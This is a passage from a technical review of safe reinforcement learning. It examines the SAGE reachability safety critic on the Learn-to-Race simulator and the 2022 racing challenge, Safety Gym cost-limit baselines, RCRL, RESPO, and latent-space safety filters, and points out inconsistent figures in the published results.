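where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choice of action is, and $\alpha$ is the weight on it. The entropy bonus keeps the policy trying different actions. SAC can also learn from actions that some other policy chose. SAGE needs this property, because the safety policy sometimes takes over.

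One step of training goes as follows.

1. The encoder turns the camera image into 32 numbers, and the program adds the encoded speed to form $x$.
2. The task policy proposes an action $u$.
3. The safety critic evaluates the proposal. If $Q(x,u) < \epsilon$, with $\epsilon = 3.0$ m, the program discards $u$ and uses the safety policy's action $\pi_S(x)$.
4. The simulator carries out the action and returns the next image and speed, the reward and the distance to the road edge.
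5. The program stores the transition in a replay buffer, a memory of past transitions.
6. It draws a random batch from the buffer and moves $Q(x,u)$ towards the target of the discounted safety update, with $Q\big(x',\pi_S(x')\big)$ as the value of the next state.
7. It adjusts the safety policy to raise $Q(x,\pi_S(x))$.
8. It updates the task policy and its own critic with SAC, using the rewards.

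After training, the car needs only the first three steps and a way to carry out the chosen action. The target in step 6 is the same as the one for the toy systems, except that it uses the learned policy $\pi_S$ instead of the optimal policy.

The target can never exceed the present margin $l(x)$. If the critic has learned its targets well, a car 2 m from the edge will therefore have a safety value of at most 2 m. With a threshold of 3 m, the switch will give control of that car to the safety policy, even if the car is moving slowly and parallel to the edge. The same will happen anywhere within 3 m of either edge of the track.

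Part of this strip is necessary. If the distance is measured from the car's centre, which is the position that Learn-to-Race reports, a car with two wheels over the edge still has a positive margin of somewhat under a metre, even though the benchmark would record a failure. The rest of the strip is a reserve for errors in the critic, and it makes the car slower. The human experts whom Herman and colleagues recorded cut corners with their wheels close to the limit. Their published score implies that they had exactly one wheel outside the drivable area for about 0.5% of their time at Thruxton, a circuit in England. The benchmark allows this, but a working filter with a 3 m threshold would prevent it.

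### Does the constraint depend on the task policy?

Chen and colleagues argue that their constraint, unlike the cost limit in a CMDP, does not depend on the task policy. This is true of the exact safety value.

But the switch uses the critic's estimate, and the critic learns from data that the task policy helped to collect. If the car rarely exceeds 50 km/h early in training, the critic has plenty of examples of how much room a car needs at that speed. When the task policy later reaches 100 km/h, the braking distance is about four times as long, and the critic has to extrapolate until it has enough new data. It also has to extrapolate to parts of the track the car hasn't reached. For example, if the car always leaves the road at the third corner, the agent collects no images of the fourth.

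So one can write the estimate as

$$\hat Q(x,u) = Q(x,u) + e_\pi(x,u),$$

where the true value $Q$ is independent of the task policy $\pi$ but the error $e_\pi$ is not. The switch enforces $Q + e_\pi \ge \epsilon$. This means that the learned constraint moves during training after all, and that a critic trained with one task policy may not be accurate enough to supervise a faster one.

The switch also affects which of the critic's errors get corrected. If the critic overestimates the safety of a dangerous action, the filter allows it, the car leaves the road and the buffer gains a counterexample. If the critic underestimates the safety of a harmless action, the safety policy takes over and the car doesn't try it. So I expect excessive caution to last longer than excessive confidence, although the safety policy's driving supplies some data about the same states.

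SAGE trains its two policies together, so the critic and the safety policy both start with random weights, and an override is at first no safer than the action it replaces. Chen and colleagues envisage starting a practical system from a simple vehicle model or recorded driving, then refining it with experience. They found that even when training started from random weights, the separate safety networks substantially improved SAGE's early performance compared with plain SAC.

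### Does the target err on the safe side?

The second claim is that replacing the best possible action with the safety policy's action makes the target cautious. For any critic $Q$,

$$Q\big(x',\pi_S(x')\big) \;\le\; \max_{u'} Q(x',u'),$$

because the safety policy can at best match the maximum. If the critic exactly evaluates an imperfect safety policy, and the discount factor is close enough to 1, the result is the smallest margin that will occur when this policy takes over. That can't be larger than the true safety value, which assumes the best possible driving. It is also a useful number for a filter, because the policy it describes is the one that will have to rescue the car.

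With an approximate critic, the inequality still holds, but only between two estimates, so the left side may still exceed the true value. Suppose three actions all have a true value of 2 m, and the critic estimates them at 1, 2 and 3 m. Its errors average zero, but training pushes the safety policy towards the action with the highest estimate, so the policy picks the third and the target uses 3 m instead of 2 m. The critic then passes part of this error back to earlier states. Ordinary critics in reinforcement learning have long had this problem, and standard versions of SAC counter it by training two critics and using the lower estimate.

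Discounting also raises the value, as the toy examples showed. SAGE's target therefore has one cautious bias, from the imperfect safety policy, and at least two optimistic ones. Experiments are needed to tell whether the target is too cautious or too optimistic at a given corner.

The cap at the current margin limits how far an error in the next estimate can inflate the target. A car 4 m from the edge never gets a target above 4 m. An ordinary critic of summed rewards has no such measured ceiling at each step. The cap is least useful in the most important case, when a fast car in the middle of a wide track can no longer make the next corner, because the margin is large but the true safety value is negative.

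### Lap completion at Thruxton

Chen and colleagues trained SAGE on the Thruxton circuit with five random seeds. They compared it with plain SAC and with two drivers, SafeSAC and SafeRandom, whose filter used a fixed safety value computed in advance from a nominal model of the car. SafeSAC applies this filter to a SAC task policy, while SafeRandom applies it to randomly chosen actions.

| Driver | Safety filter | Share of the lap completed |
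| --- | --- | --- |
| Human experts | None | 100% |
| Model predictive controller | None | 100% |
| SAGE | Learned from camera embedding and speed | 79.9 ± 23.2% |
| SafeRandom | Nominal model | 63.6% |
| SAC | None | 61.6 ± 38.6% |
| SafeSAC | Nominal model | 49.1 ± 41.7% |

A model predictive controller repeatedly plans a short stretch ahead with equations of motion, carries out the first action and plans again. The controller used here follows the centreline at a preset 12.5 m/s (45 km/h). Herman and colleagues chose this conservative speed partly to produce demonstrations that are easy to learn from. The controller's perfect score therefore shows that a slow car with a reference line can complete the track reliably, but it isn't evidence that the controller races well.

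SAGE has the highest average completion of the learned drivers and the smallest spread, but five seeds are few for results this variable. It leads SAC by 18 percentage points and SafeSAC by 31. If the figures after the ± are standard deviations over seeds, the standard errors of these differences are about 20 and 21 points. I think SAGE is probably better than both, because the result agrees with the behaviour described below, but the completion figures alone don't establish it.

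Both versions of the paper claim a new state of the art on the benchmark, but it is unclear what the previous record was. The SAC agent that Herman and colleagues trained completed 31.1% of a three-lap episode, or about 93% of a single lap, after more than a million steps, which is further than SAGE's average of 79.9%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Herman and colleagues averaged three test episodes, apparently of a single trained agent, while Chen and colleagues averaged over five training runs. Still, SAC had clearly done better on this track than the SAC baseline in the SAGE comparison.

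### Why the nominal-model filter spun the car

SafeSAC did worse than SafeRandom in the table, which is surprising because both had the same kind of filter and SafeSAC also had a policy that was learning to drive. The equations of the nominal model explain why this could happen.

The model is a kinematic bicycle, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. In its usual form, with position $(p_x,p_y)$, heading $\phi$, speed $v$, steering angle $\delta$, acceleration $a$ and wheelbase $L$, it reads

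$$\dot p_x = v\cos\phi,\qquad \dot p_y = v\sin\phi,\qquad \dot\phi = \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta,\qquad \dot v = a.$$

A grid solver can handle these four variables. The safest action is the one that maximises the rate of change of the safety value. Only two terms in that rate depend on the action:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial v}\,a \;+\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{v}{L}\tan\delta.$$

The first term is a constant times $a$, so its maximum lies at one end of the permitted range. Near the edge of the safe set, more speed usually makes the car less safe, which makes the constant negative and full braking the best $a$. The second term always increases or always decreases with $\delta$, so its maximum is at full lock to one side. When the estimated value falls below the threshold, the system therefore switches abruptly from the task policy's action to full braking and full steering lock.

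This explains the hard braking. Chen and colleagues describe the nominal-model filter as extremely conservative. They report that, with a large enough safety margin, it kept a driver that chose random actions on the track most of the time.

Spinning is the result of what the model omits. It has no tyres, so the car always goes exactly where its wheels point. The sideways acceleration it assumes is

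$$v\,\dot\phi = \frac{v^2}{L}\tan\delta,$$

and there is no upper limit on it. For a wheelbase of 3 m and a steering angle of 10 degrees, this is 5.9 m/s² at 10 m/s, which tyres can provide on dry asphalt. At 30 m/s it is 53 m/s², more than five times the acceleration of gravity. Ordinary tyres manage about 10 m/s². Full braking makes matters worse because braking and cornering share the same grip. At high speed, therefore, the action that the model rates as safest can make the car lose traction and spin, and Chen and colleagues observed this with SafeSAC.

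A driver that chooses throttle and brake at random rarely goes fast, and the random agent that Herman and colleagues tested without a filter averaged 12 km/h. SafeRandom therefore probably stayed mostly at speeds where the nominal model describes the car fairly well. SafeSAC's task policy learned to go faster and reached speeds at which the safety controller's intervention was itself dangerous. *Safety-aware Policy Optimisation for Autonomous Racing* warns in its abstract that reachability guarantees depend on the quality of the model, as SafeSAC illustrates.

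SAGE's safety policy learned from transitions in the full simulator, where tyres can slide. According to Chen and colleagues, it learned to steer back from the road boundary with little loss of speed, and got through an S-shaped pair of corners that troubled SafeSAC. I think this is the best evidence for learning the safety value instead of computing it from a simple model. But it doesn't show that a better model would have failed, because the nominal filter did not model grip at all. Even a crude limit on sideways acceleration might have prevented many of the spins.

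### Figures that do not agree

Three of the published figures don't fit with the rest. The first is the completion rate for SafeRandom, which combines random driving with a nominal-model filter. The rate is over 80% in the text of the SAGE paper but 63.6% in its table. SafeRandom is about level with plain SAC if the table is correct, but would match SAGE's average if the text is correct.

SAGE's own episode duration also doesn't fit its average speed and 79.9% lap completion. The table lists about 59 seconds and about 53 km/h. *Learn-to-Race Challenge 2022* (Francis, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the length of a Thruxton lap as 3.8 km. At 53 km/h, a car covers 0.87 km in 59 seconds, which is 23% of a lap. Completing 79.9% would take about 206 seconds. A unit conversion doesn't explain the mismatch, because Learn-to-Race's *Task Overview* defines these quantities in seconds and kilometres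 per hour.

Averaging over runs of different speeds does not fully account for this. Even if the fast runs covered all the distance and the slow ones none, an average completion of 79.9% and an average speed of 53 km/h would imply an average duration of at least 165 seconds. By contrast, the durations and speeds that Herman and colleagues published for Thruxton fit the track length well. For example, their model predictive controller took 904 seconds to drive three laps at 45.1 km/h, and covering the 11.4 km of those laps at that speed would take 910 seconds.

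The last mismatch is in the human experts' speed at Thruxton, which Herman and colleagues report as 171.2 km/h and the SAGE table lists as 79.29 km/h. The experts took 235.8 seconds for three laps, or 78.6 seconds per lap, so the lower number may be a lap time entered in the speed column. Either way, the higher figure is the right one for comparing SAGE with people. At 53 km/h, SAGE was somewhat faster than the model predictive controller but less than a third as fast as the human experts.

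This makes the speed and duration columns weak evidence of how well SAGE balanced safety and speed, but it doesn't change the listed completion rates for SAGE, SAC and SafeSAC.

### The 2022 challenge

From December 2021, teams outside the project could try the same problem in a competition hosted by AIcrowd. The competition page, *Learn-to-Race Autonomous Racing Virtual Challenge*, describes the task as building a reinforcement learning agent that drives as fast as possible within safety constraints, and includes the SAGE paper in its reading list. In total, 46 teams made 733 submissions. AIcrowd's *Learn-to-Race Competition Official Rules* did not restrict how an agent worked, so teams could also use conventional controllers.

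The evaluation inputs resembled SAGE's. Agents received colour images from cameras on the front, left and right of the car, along with its speed but not its position. During development, teams could use everything the simulator offered, including the car's position and segmentation masks, which mark the pixels that belong to the road.

In the first stage, teams submitted agents for Thruxton, where they could practise as much as they liked. The ten best advanced to a second stage on the North Road track at Las Vegas Motor Speedway, which wasn't part of the development environment. Each agent had one hour to practise and update its networks there before three evaluation laps. The organisers also limited the time for each lap to what it would take at 30 km/h, so that nobody could win on safety by driving very slowly.

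The car committed a safety infraction if two of its wheels left the drivable area, it hit something or it got stuck. It then restarted from a standstill at the beginning of the next track segment. The main safety measure was the success rate, the share of segments that the car completed without an infraction. Francis and colleagues introduced this measure because lap completion varies too much. If the car fails near the start of a 3.8 km lap, the rest of the lap doesn't count, however well the car would have driven it.

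A rough conversion shows how much this matters for reading SAGE's results. Thruxton has ten segments. If a car passes each one with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, the expected share of whole segments completed before the first failure is

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} p^k.$$

For $p = 0.96$ this is 80%, and for $p = 0.91$ it is 62%. On these assumptions, SAGE's lead over SAC corresponds to failing on 4% of segments instead of 9%. Real failures cluster at difficult corners, so the true numbers will differ. The SAC agent of Herman and colleagues, for example, kept failing near the finish line. But even with a 4% chance of failure per segment, only about two laps in three would be free of infractions.

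Teams were ranked on success rate first. To separate ties in the second stage, the organisers added a speed score and a safety score:

$$\frac{\text{speed}_i}{\max_j \text{speed}_j} + \max\Big(1-\frac{n_i}{\operatorname{median}_j n_j},\,-1\Big),$$

where $n_i$ is team $i$'s number of infractions during the practice hour. No infractions earned one point, the median number earned nothing and twice the median or more cost a point. In practice this hardly mattered, because all the second-stage entries with a perfect success rate also have zero infractions in the published results, so speed decided their order. Some of the other infraction counts are fractions such as 4.333, which look like averages over three laps and not like totals for a practice hour. I wouldn't conclude from the zeros that the practice hour was free of mistakes.

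On Thruxton, 12 of the 23 single-camera entries had a perfect success rate, and the fastest of them averaged 152 km/h. Eight single-camera entries have second-stage results from a new track, Las Vegas, where five again completed every segment. An entry that had driven Thruxton perfectly at 116 km/h failed every segment in Las Vegas, and another's success rate fell from 100% to 10%. The fastest Thruxton entry stayed safe but slowed to 45 km/h. Performance on the training track was a poor guide to safety elsewhere, and SAGE's published racing results all come from Thruxton, where it trained.

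### What the winning team tried first

The single-camera winners, Mares and colleagues from the University of Adelaide, drove at 92.5 km/h in Las Vegas without an infraction. Human experts had averaged 114 km/h on the same track. The team began with an approach similar to SAGE's task policy. A variational autoencoder compressed the camera images, and SAC learned steering and acceleration from the latent vectors. With the default reward, the car swung from side to side around the centreline, so the team added penalties for sharp steering and for spending a long time in a segment.

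None of these versions completed the track without an infraction. Mares and colleagues also suspected that an encoder trained on ordinary images would fit the scenery of one circuit too closely, so they tried encoding edges and the apparent motion between frames instead. The cars got slightly further on average, but drove more slowly.

The amount of training may explain much of this. The runs with different encoders lasted 10 to 20 hours at 5 frames per second, or roughly 180,000 to 360,000 steps, whereas the SAC agent of Herman and colleagues had needed over a million to complete most of a lap. Mares and colleagues acknowledge that they weren't willing to commit the time and computing resources for more exploration. Their agent also had no safety critic or filter. The experiment is therefore evidence about SAC on camera embeddings after limited training, and provides little evidence about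 whether SAGE's safety value would have helped.

The winning system used learning only for perception. One network labelled each pixel as road or not road. A conventional controller steered towards the centre of the labelled area, and another set the speed from the curvature ahead. With this setup, the car drove the Las Vegas track at 70.9 km/h. A second network provided the remaining speed by recognising three types of zone, such as a fast straight or the approach to a tight corner, so that the car could go faster than its view ahead would otherwise allow. The team had drawn the zones by hand for each track, including Las Vegas, so people did part of the adaptation to the "unseen" track.

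The best multi-camera entry followed a similar plan. It projected the detected road boundaries onto the ground and passed them to a model predictive controller with a bicycle model, the same type of model that had caused SafeSAC to spin. This time the designers manually limited the planned sideways acceleration to 2 m/s², which they found rarely exceeded the available grip. With this limit accounting for the tyres, the simple model was good enough for the car to complete Las Vegas at 84 km/h with no infractions.

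Francis and colleagues note that the top teams generally used such modular systems instead of end-to-end reinforcement learning. Parts of these systems could also help train a safety critic like SAGE's without a map. A network that finds the road edge in an image, combined with the camera's known position on the car, can estimate the distance $l(x)$ that SAGE took from the simulator. But errors in that distance would cause errors in the safety target, and the road-finding network needs labelled images. Mares and colleagues fine-tuned theirs during the practice hour in Las Vegas, using correct road masks from the simulator.

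## Counting constraint violations in Safety Gym

In the racing simulator, each attempt ended when the car left the track, so it contained at most one failure. Chen and colleagues also tested their safety critic in Safety Gym, a collection of simulated tasks in which a robot can break a constraint, carry on and break it again. Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019 with their paper *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, to give researchers a common way to count violations.

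### Eight hazards and a goal

CarGoal1 and PointGoal1 are the same task with different robots. Car has two separately powered wheels and a third that rolls freely. Point has one control for turning and one for moving forwards or backwards. The robot has to drive to a goal on a flat floor with eight hazards and one vase. Each time it arrives, the goal moves somewhere else, until the run ends after 1,000 steps. The robot is rewarded for moving towards the goal and gets a bonus for reaching it. The layout changes at random before every run, so the robot can't memorise a route.

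The hazards are circles on the floor with a radius of 0.2 in the simulator's units. They don't stop or damage the robot, but every step inside one adds 1 to the cost. Hitting the vase adds nothing to the cost in these two tasks. The shortest route to the goal often goes through a hazard, and a robot trained only on the reward will take it.

Neither robot has a camera, so the safety value receives simulated LiDAR readings and motion-sensor measurements, including speed. A real LiDAR measures distances with reflected laser light, but Safety Gym by default takes the objects' positions from the simulator and fills 16 bins around the robot with numbers for how near the objects in each direction are. Hazards, goals and vases each have their own 16 bins, which makes 48 numbers.

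### How the baselines enforce a cost limit

The two constrained baselines, PPO-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), treat the task as a CMDP. Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average cost of 25 per run, which allows the robot to spend up to 2.5% of its time in hazards on average.

PPO-Lagrangian builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps and keeps each new version close to the last. It maximises the penalised reward from the first section, $J_r - \lambda\,(J_c - d)$, with averages per run and a limit of $d = 25$. In its simplest form, the update of the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is

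$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big\},$$

with a small step size $\eta$. Suppose $\eta = 0.01$ and $\lambda$ starts at zero. If the latest batch of runs has an average cost of 60, $\lambda$ rises to 0.35, and from then on a step in a hazard cancels 0.35 units of reward. If the average cost later drops to 15, $\lambda$ falls by 0.1 and hazards become cheaper again. The process can only settle where the cost equals the limit, or below the limit with $\lambda$ at zero. Since the multiplier reacts only after the cost has changed, it can overshoot, which the PID-controlled multiplier in a later section is meant to dampen.

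CPO has no multiplier that carries over from one update to the next. Before each update it predicts how a small change $\Delta$ in the policy's parameters would affect reward and cost, and solves

$$\max_{\Delta}\; g\cdot\Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad (J_c - d) + b\cdot\Delta \le 0, \qquad D(\Delta) \le \delta.$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of the reward and the cost, and $D$ measures how much the policy's behaviour changes. If the average cost is 30, the update has to lower the predicted cost by at least 5. In principle this keeps the policy within the limit throughout training, but the prediction is a linear approximation, so the true cost can still exceed the limit.

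The table gives Ray and colleagues' results, relative to unconstrained PPO, for the nine tasks at the same difficulty level as CarGoal1 and PointGoal1. They ran each method three times on each task.

| Method | Reward | Cost in excess of the limit | Cost over the whole of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CPO | 0.946 | 0.757 | 0.725 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.354 | 0.034 | 0.299 |

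PPO-Lagrangian roughly kept to the limit but gave up almost two thirds of the reward. CPO mostly failed to keep to the limit, which surprised Ray and colleagues because Achiam and others had reported the opposite when they introduced CPO in 2017. Ray and colleagues attribute the failure to approximation errors, and note that they left out a learned failure predictor used in the original work. They also caution that they tuned all the methods by hand.

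### One crash in a hundred runs

A policy can keep to such a limit and still crash. For example, a robot might drive fast among pillars, the rigid obstacles in some of the other Safety Gym tasks, and touch nothing in 99 runs out of 100. In the remaining run, it hits a pillar halfway through and stays pressed against it for the last 500 steps, at a cost of 1 per step. Its average cost is 500/100 = 5, a fifth of the limit. A second robot that never hits a pillar but clips the edge of a hazard for 30 steps in every run has an average cost of 30, which exceeds the limit.

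PPO-Lagrangian would not correct the first robot's behavior. With $J_c - d = -20$, the multiplier falls to zero and training continues as if there were no constraint. Random variation between batches seldom changes this. Ray and colleagues used 30 runs per update for Car and Point, and 74% of such batches would contain no crash. A batch with one crash has an average cost of about 17, still under the limit. Only about 4% of batches would contain the two or more crashes needed to raise the multiplier.

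A designer can assign a higher cost to crashes. At 10,000 per crash, the first robot's average cost is 100 and it fails the test, but a robot that crashes once in 400 runs meets the limit exactly. Raising the cost further lowers the permitted crash rate, but never to zero. Under the constraint $V(x) \ge 0$, by contrast, both robots fail, however rare or brief their violations are.

### PPO-SAGE against the baselines

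Chen and colleagues combined their safety critic and safety policy with a PPO task policy and called the result PPO-SAGE. It switches between the two policies as the racing system does, with a threshold of 0.25. They chose this threshold mainly to cover the hazards' radius of 0.2, which suggests that distances are measured to the hazards' centres and that the margin beyond the edge was only about 0.05.

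They trained each method five times on both tasks. PPO-SAGE had far fewer violations than PPO, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, and the number fell during training. They report that its average cost per run was 86.64% lower than PPO-Lagrangian's, and its cumulative cost over training was 52.48% lower. If PPO-Lagrangian ended close to its cost limit of 25, PPO-SAGE was still in a hazard for about 3 of every 1,000 steps.

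The gap between the two percentages suggests that many of PPO-SAGE's violations came early. If PPO-Lagrangian's cost was never lower during training than at the end, PPO-SAGE's average cost over all of training was at least 3.6 times its final cost. Early violations are expected because the critic and the safety policy both start with random weights. The low discount factor at the start of training, which makes the safety value too optimistic, probably adds to them.

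Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to errors in the neural networks. They also concede that PPO-SAGE loses task performance because it has no way to accept an occasional violation. They show this loss in learning curves but don't state its size, so it is hard to judge how much performance is lost for the added safety. The violation count alone doesn't measure this, since a robot that stood still in a safe spot would have no violations, although they describe PPO-SAGE as steering around obstacles to reach its goals.

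The comparison is also lopsided because the baselines ran with their default settings, including the cost limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian was designed to use up to that limit, so a higher cost than PPO-SAGE's doesn't mean it failed. Among methods that meet the limit, Ray and colleagues recommend ranking one above another only if it does better on either reward or cost during training and no worse on the other. If PPO-SAGE earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian, neither ranks above the other. A more informative test would run PPO-Lagrangian with several limits, including some near 3, and compare rewards at equal cost.

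As in the toy systems, the reachability critic learned from distances, while the baselines' cost critics learned from a signal of 0 or 1. The difference is smaller here because every policy receives the LiDAR readings as input, but only the reachability critic had a training target that changed as the robot approached a hazard. Chen and colleagues didn't test a baseline whose cost rises with proximity, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the safety value from that of the distances.

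### The case for an absolute constraint

The argument for replacing the cost limit with a safety value has five steps.

1. Some failures are unacceptable, however much reward they bring.
2. Whether such a failure happens depends on the worst moment of a run. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a car needs a safe distance from traffic at all times, and that a good average distance is no help in a collision.
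3. A limit on average cost lets good moments, or good runs, make up for bad ones.
4. The constraint should therefore apply to the smallest margin, from every state.
5. A vehicle inside the safe set can always satisfy this, so the constraint doesn't demand the impossible.

Step 1 is convincing for a car that might hit a pedestrian, but much less so for circles on a floor. Ray and colleagues deliberately left the choice of limit to the designer, and argue that beyond some point a lower cost no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. They also list CMDP variants that, instead of average cost, limit the probability of a high total cost or the average cost over the worst few percent of runs.

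Step 2 holds for collisions but not for harm that builds up, such as wear or exposure to heat. Yu and colleagues' answer is to include the remaining budget for harm in the state. That budget can then serve as the margin function, and the constraint becomes that it never drops below zero.

Step 3 is the weak point because it holds only for cost limits above zero. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) prove in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the expected total cost from a state is zero exactly when the policy never violates the constraint from there. Costs are never negative, so they can add up to zero only if each of them is zero. In theory, a cost limit of zero therefore rules out violations as strictly as a safety value does.

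Setting $d = 0$ works badly in training. The multiplier update adds $\eta J_c$, which is never negative, so $\lambda$ can never decrease. When Ganai and colleagues ran PPO-Lagrangian this way, violations were low and the reward was close to zero. *Feasible Actor-Critic*, which uses a separate multiplier for each state, was similarly cautious when they set its limit to zero in two Safety Gym tasks. These results make the practical case for safety values, which can also learn from near misses, stronger than the logical one.

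In their 2021 work on reaching a target while avoiding failure, Hsu and colleagues found that policies trained on summed costs did not reliably solve the task in tests with a simulated particle. They attribute this to such sums being only proxies for what the designer wants.

Step 5 doesn't cover vehicles outside the safe set. No policy can satisfy the constraint from there, so maximising reward subject to $V(x) \ge 0$ has no solution. SAGE avoids this problem by switching to the safety policy. A method that trains a single policy for both reward and safety needs an objective that still makes sense when failure is certain.

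### One policy for safe and doomed states

Reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL), the method of Yu and colleagues, uses different objectives inside and outside the safe set $S$. Let $R^\pi(x)$ be the expected discounted reward from state $x$ under policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(x)$ the smallest margin that will occur if the vehicle goes on following $\pi$. With their signs reversed to match the convention used here, the problem is

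$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[R^\pi(x)\,\mathbf{1}_{x\in S} + V^\pi(x)\,\mathbf{1}_{x\notin S}\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi(x)\ge 0 \;\text{ for all starting states } x \in S.$$

A vehicle in the safe set collects as much reward as it can without a violation, while one that cannot avoid a violation ignores the reward and makes its worst violation as mild as possible. Because $V^\pi$ describes the policy in training rather than the safest possible one, RCRL does not separate safety from the task as SAGE does.

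Nobody knows the safe set in advance, and Yu and colleagues get around this with a multiplier $\lambda(x)$ that depends on the state. A neural network represents it, and training solves

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{0\le\lambda(x)\le\lambda_{\max}}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[R^\pi(x) + \lambda(x)\,V^\pi(x)\big].$$

The multiplier falls towards zero where the policy can achieve a positive margin, and the reward dominates. From a doomed state, $V^\pi$ stays negative whatever the policy does, so the multiplier climbs to its cap, marking the state as doomed, and the reward has little effect. Yu and colleagues prove convergence to a locally optimal policy under assumptions that include a finite number of states, and they acknowledge a gap between these assumptions and practice.

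In one test of RCRL, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle while staying between heights of 0.5 and 1.5, with its true position, tilt and velocities as input. Over five runs, the final policies had no violations and tracked the circle closely wherever the height limits allowed. A Lagrangian version of SAC earned more reward but broke the limits. In Safety Gym, with LiDAR input, RCRL did best on constraint violations among the methods compared, but it had more violations early in training because it explores up to the boundary of the safe set.

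RCRL's objective for doomed states is flawed because it doesn't reward a robot for leaving a hazard. Suppose the robot is 0.1 inside one. The smallest margin from now on is at best −0.1, and it's −0.1 whether the robot leaves after 5 steps or stays at that depth for 500.

Ganai and colleagues therefore count the total cost outside the safe set. Their method, Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization (RESPO), solves

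$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(1-p^*(x)\big)\,R^\pi(x) - p^*(x)\,C^\pi(x)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C^\pi(x) = 0 \;\text{ with probability } 1-p^*(x).$$

$C^\pi(x)$ is the expected discounted cost, and $p^*(x)$ is the probability that even the safest policy will violate the constraint. In a deterministic system, $p^*$ is 0 in the safe set and 1 outside it. With randomness, it can take any value from 0 to 1, and the objective weights the two goals in proportion to $p^*$. RCRL's theory covers only deterministic systems.

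RESPO learns this probability from recorded transitions with the rule

$$p(x) = \max\big\{\mathbf{1}_{\text{violation at } x},\; \gamma\,p(x')\big\}.$$

For a single transition, this is the same as SQRL's rule for its failure critic. SQRL uses the result to judge actions, whereas RESPO uses it during training to weight reward and safety in each state.

Leaving the hazard now gives a lower discounted cost than staying, provided the discount factor is high enough. Suppose returning to safety takes 10 steps, each with a cost of 1, while staying outside the safe set forever means a violation at every fifth step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted cost is 9.6 for returning and 19.4 for staying. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the figures are 6.5 and 1.4, so the policy would never return. Ganai and colleagues prove more generally that if a way back exists, the optimal policy takes one for every discount factor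 close enough to 1.

The main Safety Gym results come from five runs per method, with LiDAR and motion sensors as input. In PointButton, where a robot has to press buttons while avoiding hazards and moving objects, RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations. In CarGoal, RCRL had few violations but earned little reward. RESPO earned the most reward of the constrained methods and still had some violations.

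RCRL's results are good in one paper and erratic in the other. The tasks and implementations differ, and each team presumably knew its own method best. The cost signal may also matter. Ganai and colleagues define the cost as zero wherever there is no violation, while Yu and colleagues use a signed margin. If the RCRL baseline learned from Ganai and colleagues' cost, it had no information about near misses. It certainly had none in a test on the double integrator, where RESPO steered back into the safe set and RCRL did not. Ganai and colleagues deliberately set the cost in that test to 0 or 1 to show the difference between counting violations and recording only the worst one.

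RESPO can also combine absolute and average constraints. In one test, two simulated drones had to pass through a tunnel without ever touching the wall. They also had to stay more than 0.5 m apart and, if possible, within 0.8 m of each other for communication. RESPO kept them off the wall throughout, and temporarily relaxed the other two requirements so the drones could go through one at a time. With the other methods tested, drones hit the wall.

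### Goals and safety in one value

RCRL and RESPO still express the task as a sum of rewards. Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 puts the goal into the reachability problem as well. An ordinary reach-avoid value covers violations only up to the moment of arrival, so a robot that reaches its goal too fast to miss the hazard behind it counts as successful. Dual-objective formulations, which Sylvia Herbert, a co-author of both SAGE and RESPO, helped to introduce in 2025, can score the whole run:

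$$\min\Big\{\max_t\, g(x_t),\; \min_t\, l(x_t)\Big\},$$

where $g$ is positive at the goal. After arriving in state $x$, the robot only has to stay safe, and the best score still available is the smaller of $g(x)$ and the safety value $V(x)$. One can therefore compute $V$ first and then solve an ordinary reach-avoid problem with $\min\{g, V\}$ in place of $g$. *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026) extends decompositions of this type to systems with an adversary, and applies them to drug dosing.

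Hirsch and colleagues go further and treat reaching, avoiding and their combinations as cases of one general task. In one of their examples, the system succeeds if it either reaches its target safely or stays safe until time runs out. That would suit a robot that can't reach its goal without crossing a hazard. But under these objectives, a robot that reaches one goal scores as well as one that reaches ten, so they don't replace the reward in Safety Gym, where the goal keeps moving.

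For systems with randomness, *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) shows that the probability of reaching a target before failing exactly equals the value of an ordinary problem with summed rewards. If each run ends at the first arrival or failure, with a reward of 1 for arrival and 0 otherwise, the average total reward is the probability of success. A sum can therefore measure safety exactly, as long as a success can't offset a failure in the same run. Someone still has to decide whether a given probability, such as 99%, is high enough.

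## Computing safety values inside a learned world model

The racing car and the Safety Gym robots learned from failures in a simulator. A real car can't learn by failing, and some failures are hard to simulate or to express as a distance. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, train a network to predict what a camera will see next, then learn the safety value from the network's predictions. They call the result a latent safety filter because the safety value takes a latent vector as its input.

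### From recordings to a filter

The predicting network is a world model. Its encoder computes the current latent vector $z$ from the camera image and the previous prediction. Its transition network predicts the next latent vector $z'$ from $z$ and an action $u$. The transition network can also take its own output as input to predict many steps ahead without a new image. Researchers call such a sequence of predictions an imagined rollout.

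The method has four steps.

1. Record images and actions, and train the world model on them. This needs no rewards, distances or equations of motion, because the recordings already contain what happened next.
2. Label each recorded image as safe or failed, and train a small classifier $l(z)$ whose output is positive for safe images and negative for failed ones. The classifier serves as the margin function.
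3. Learn the safety value and a safety policy with the discounted safety update, using imagined rollouts instead of driving.
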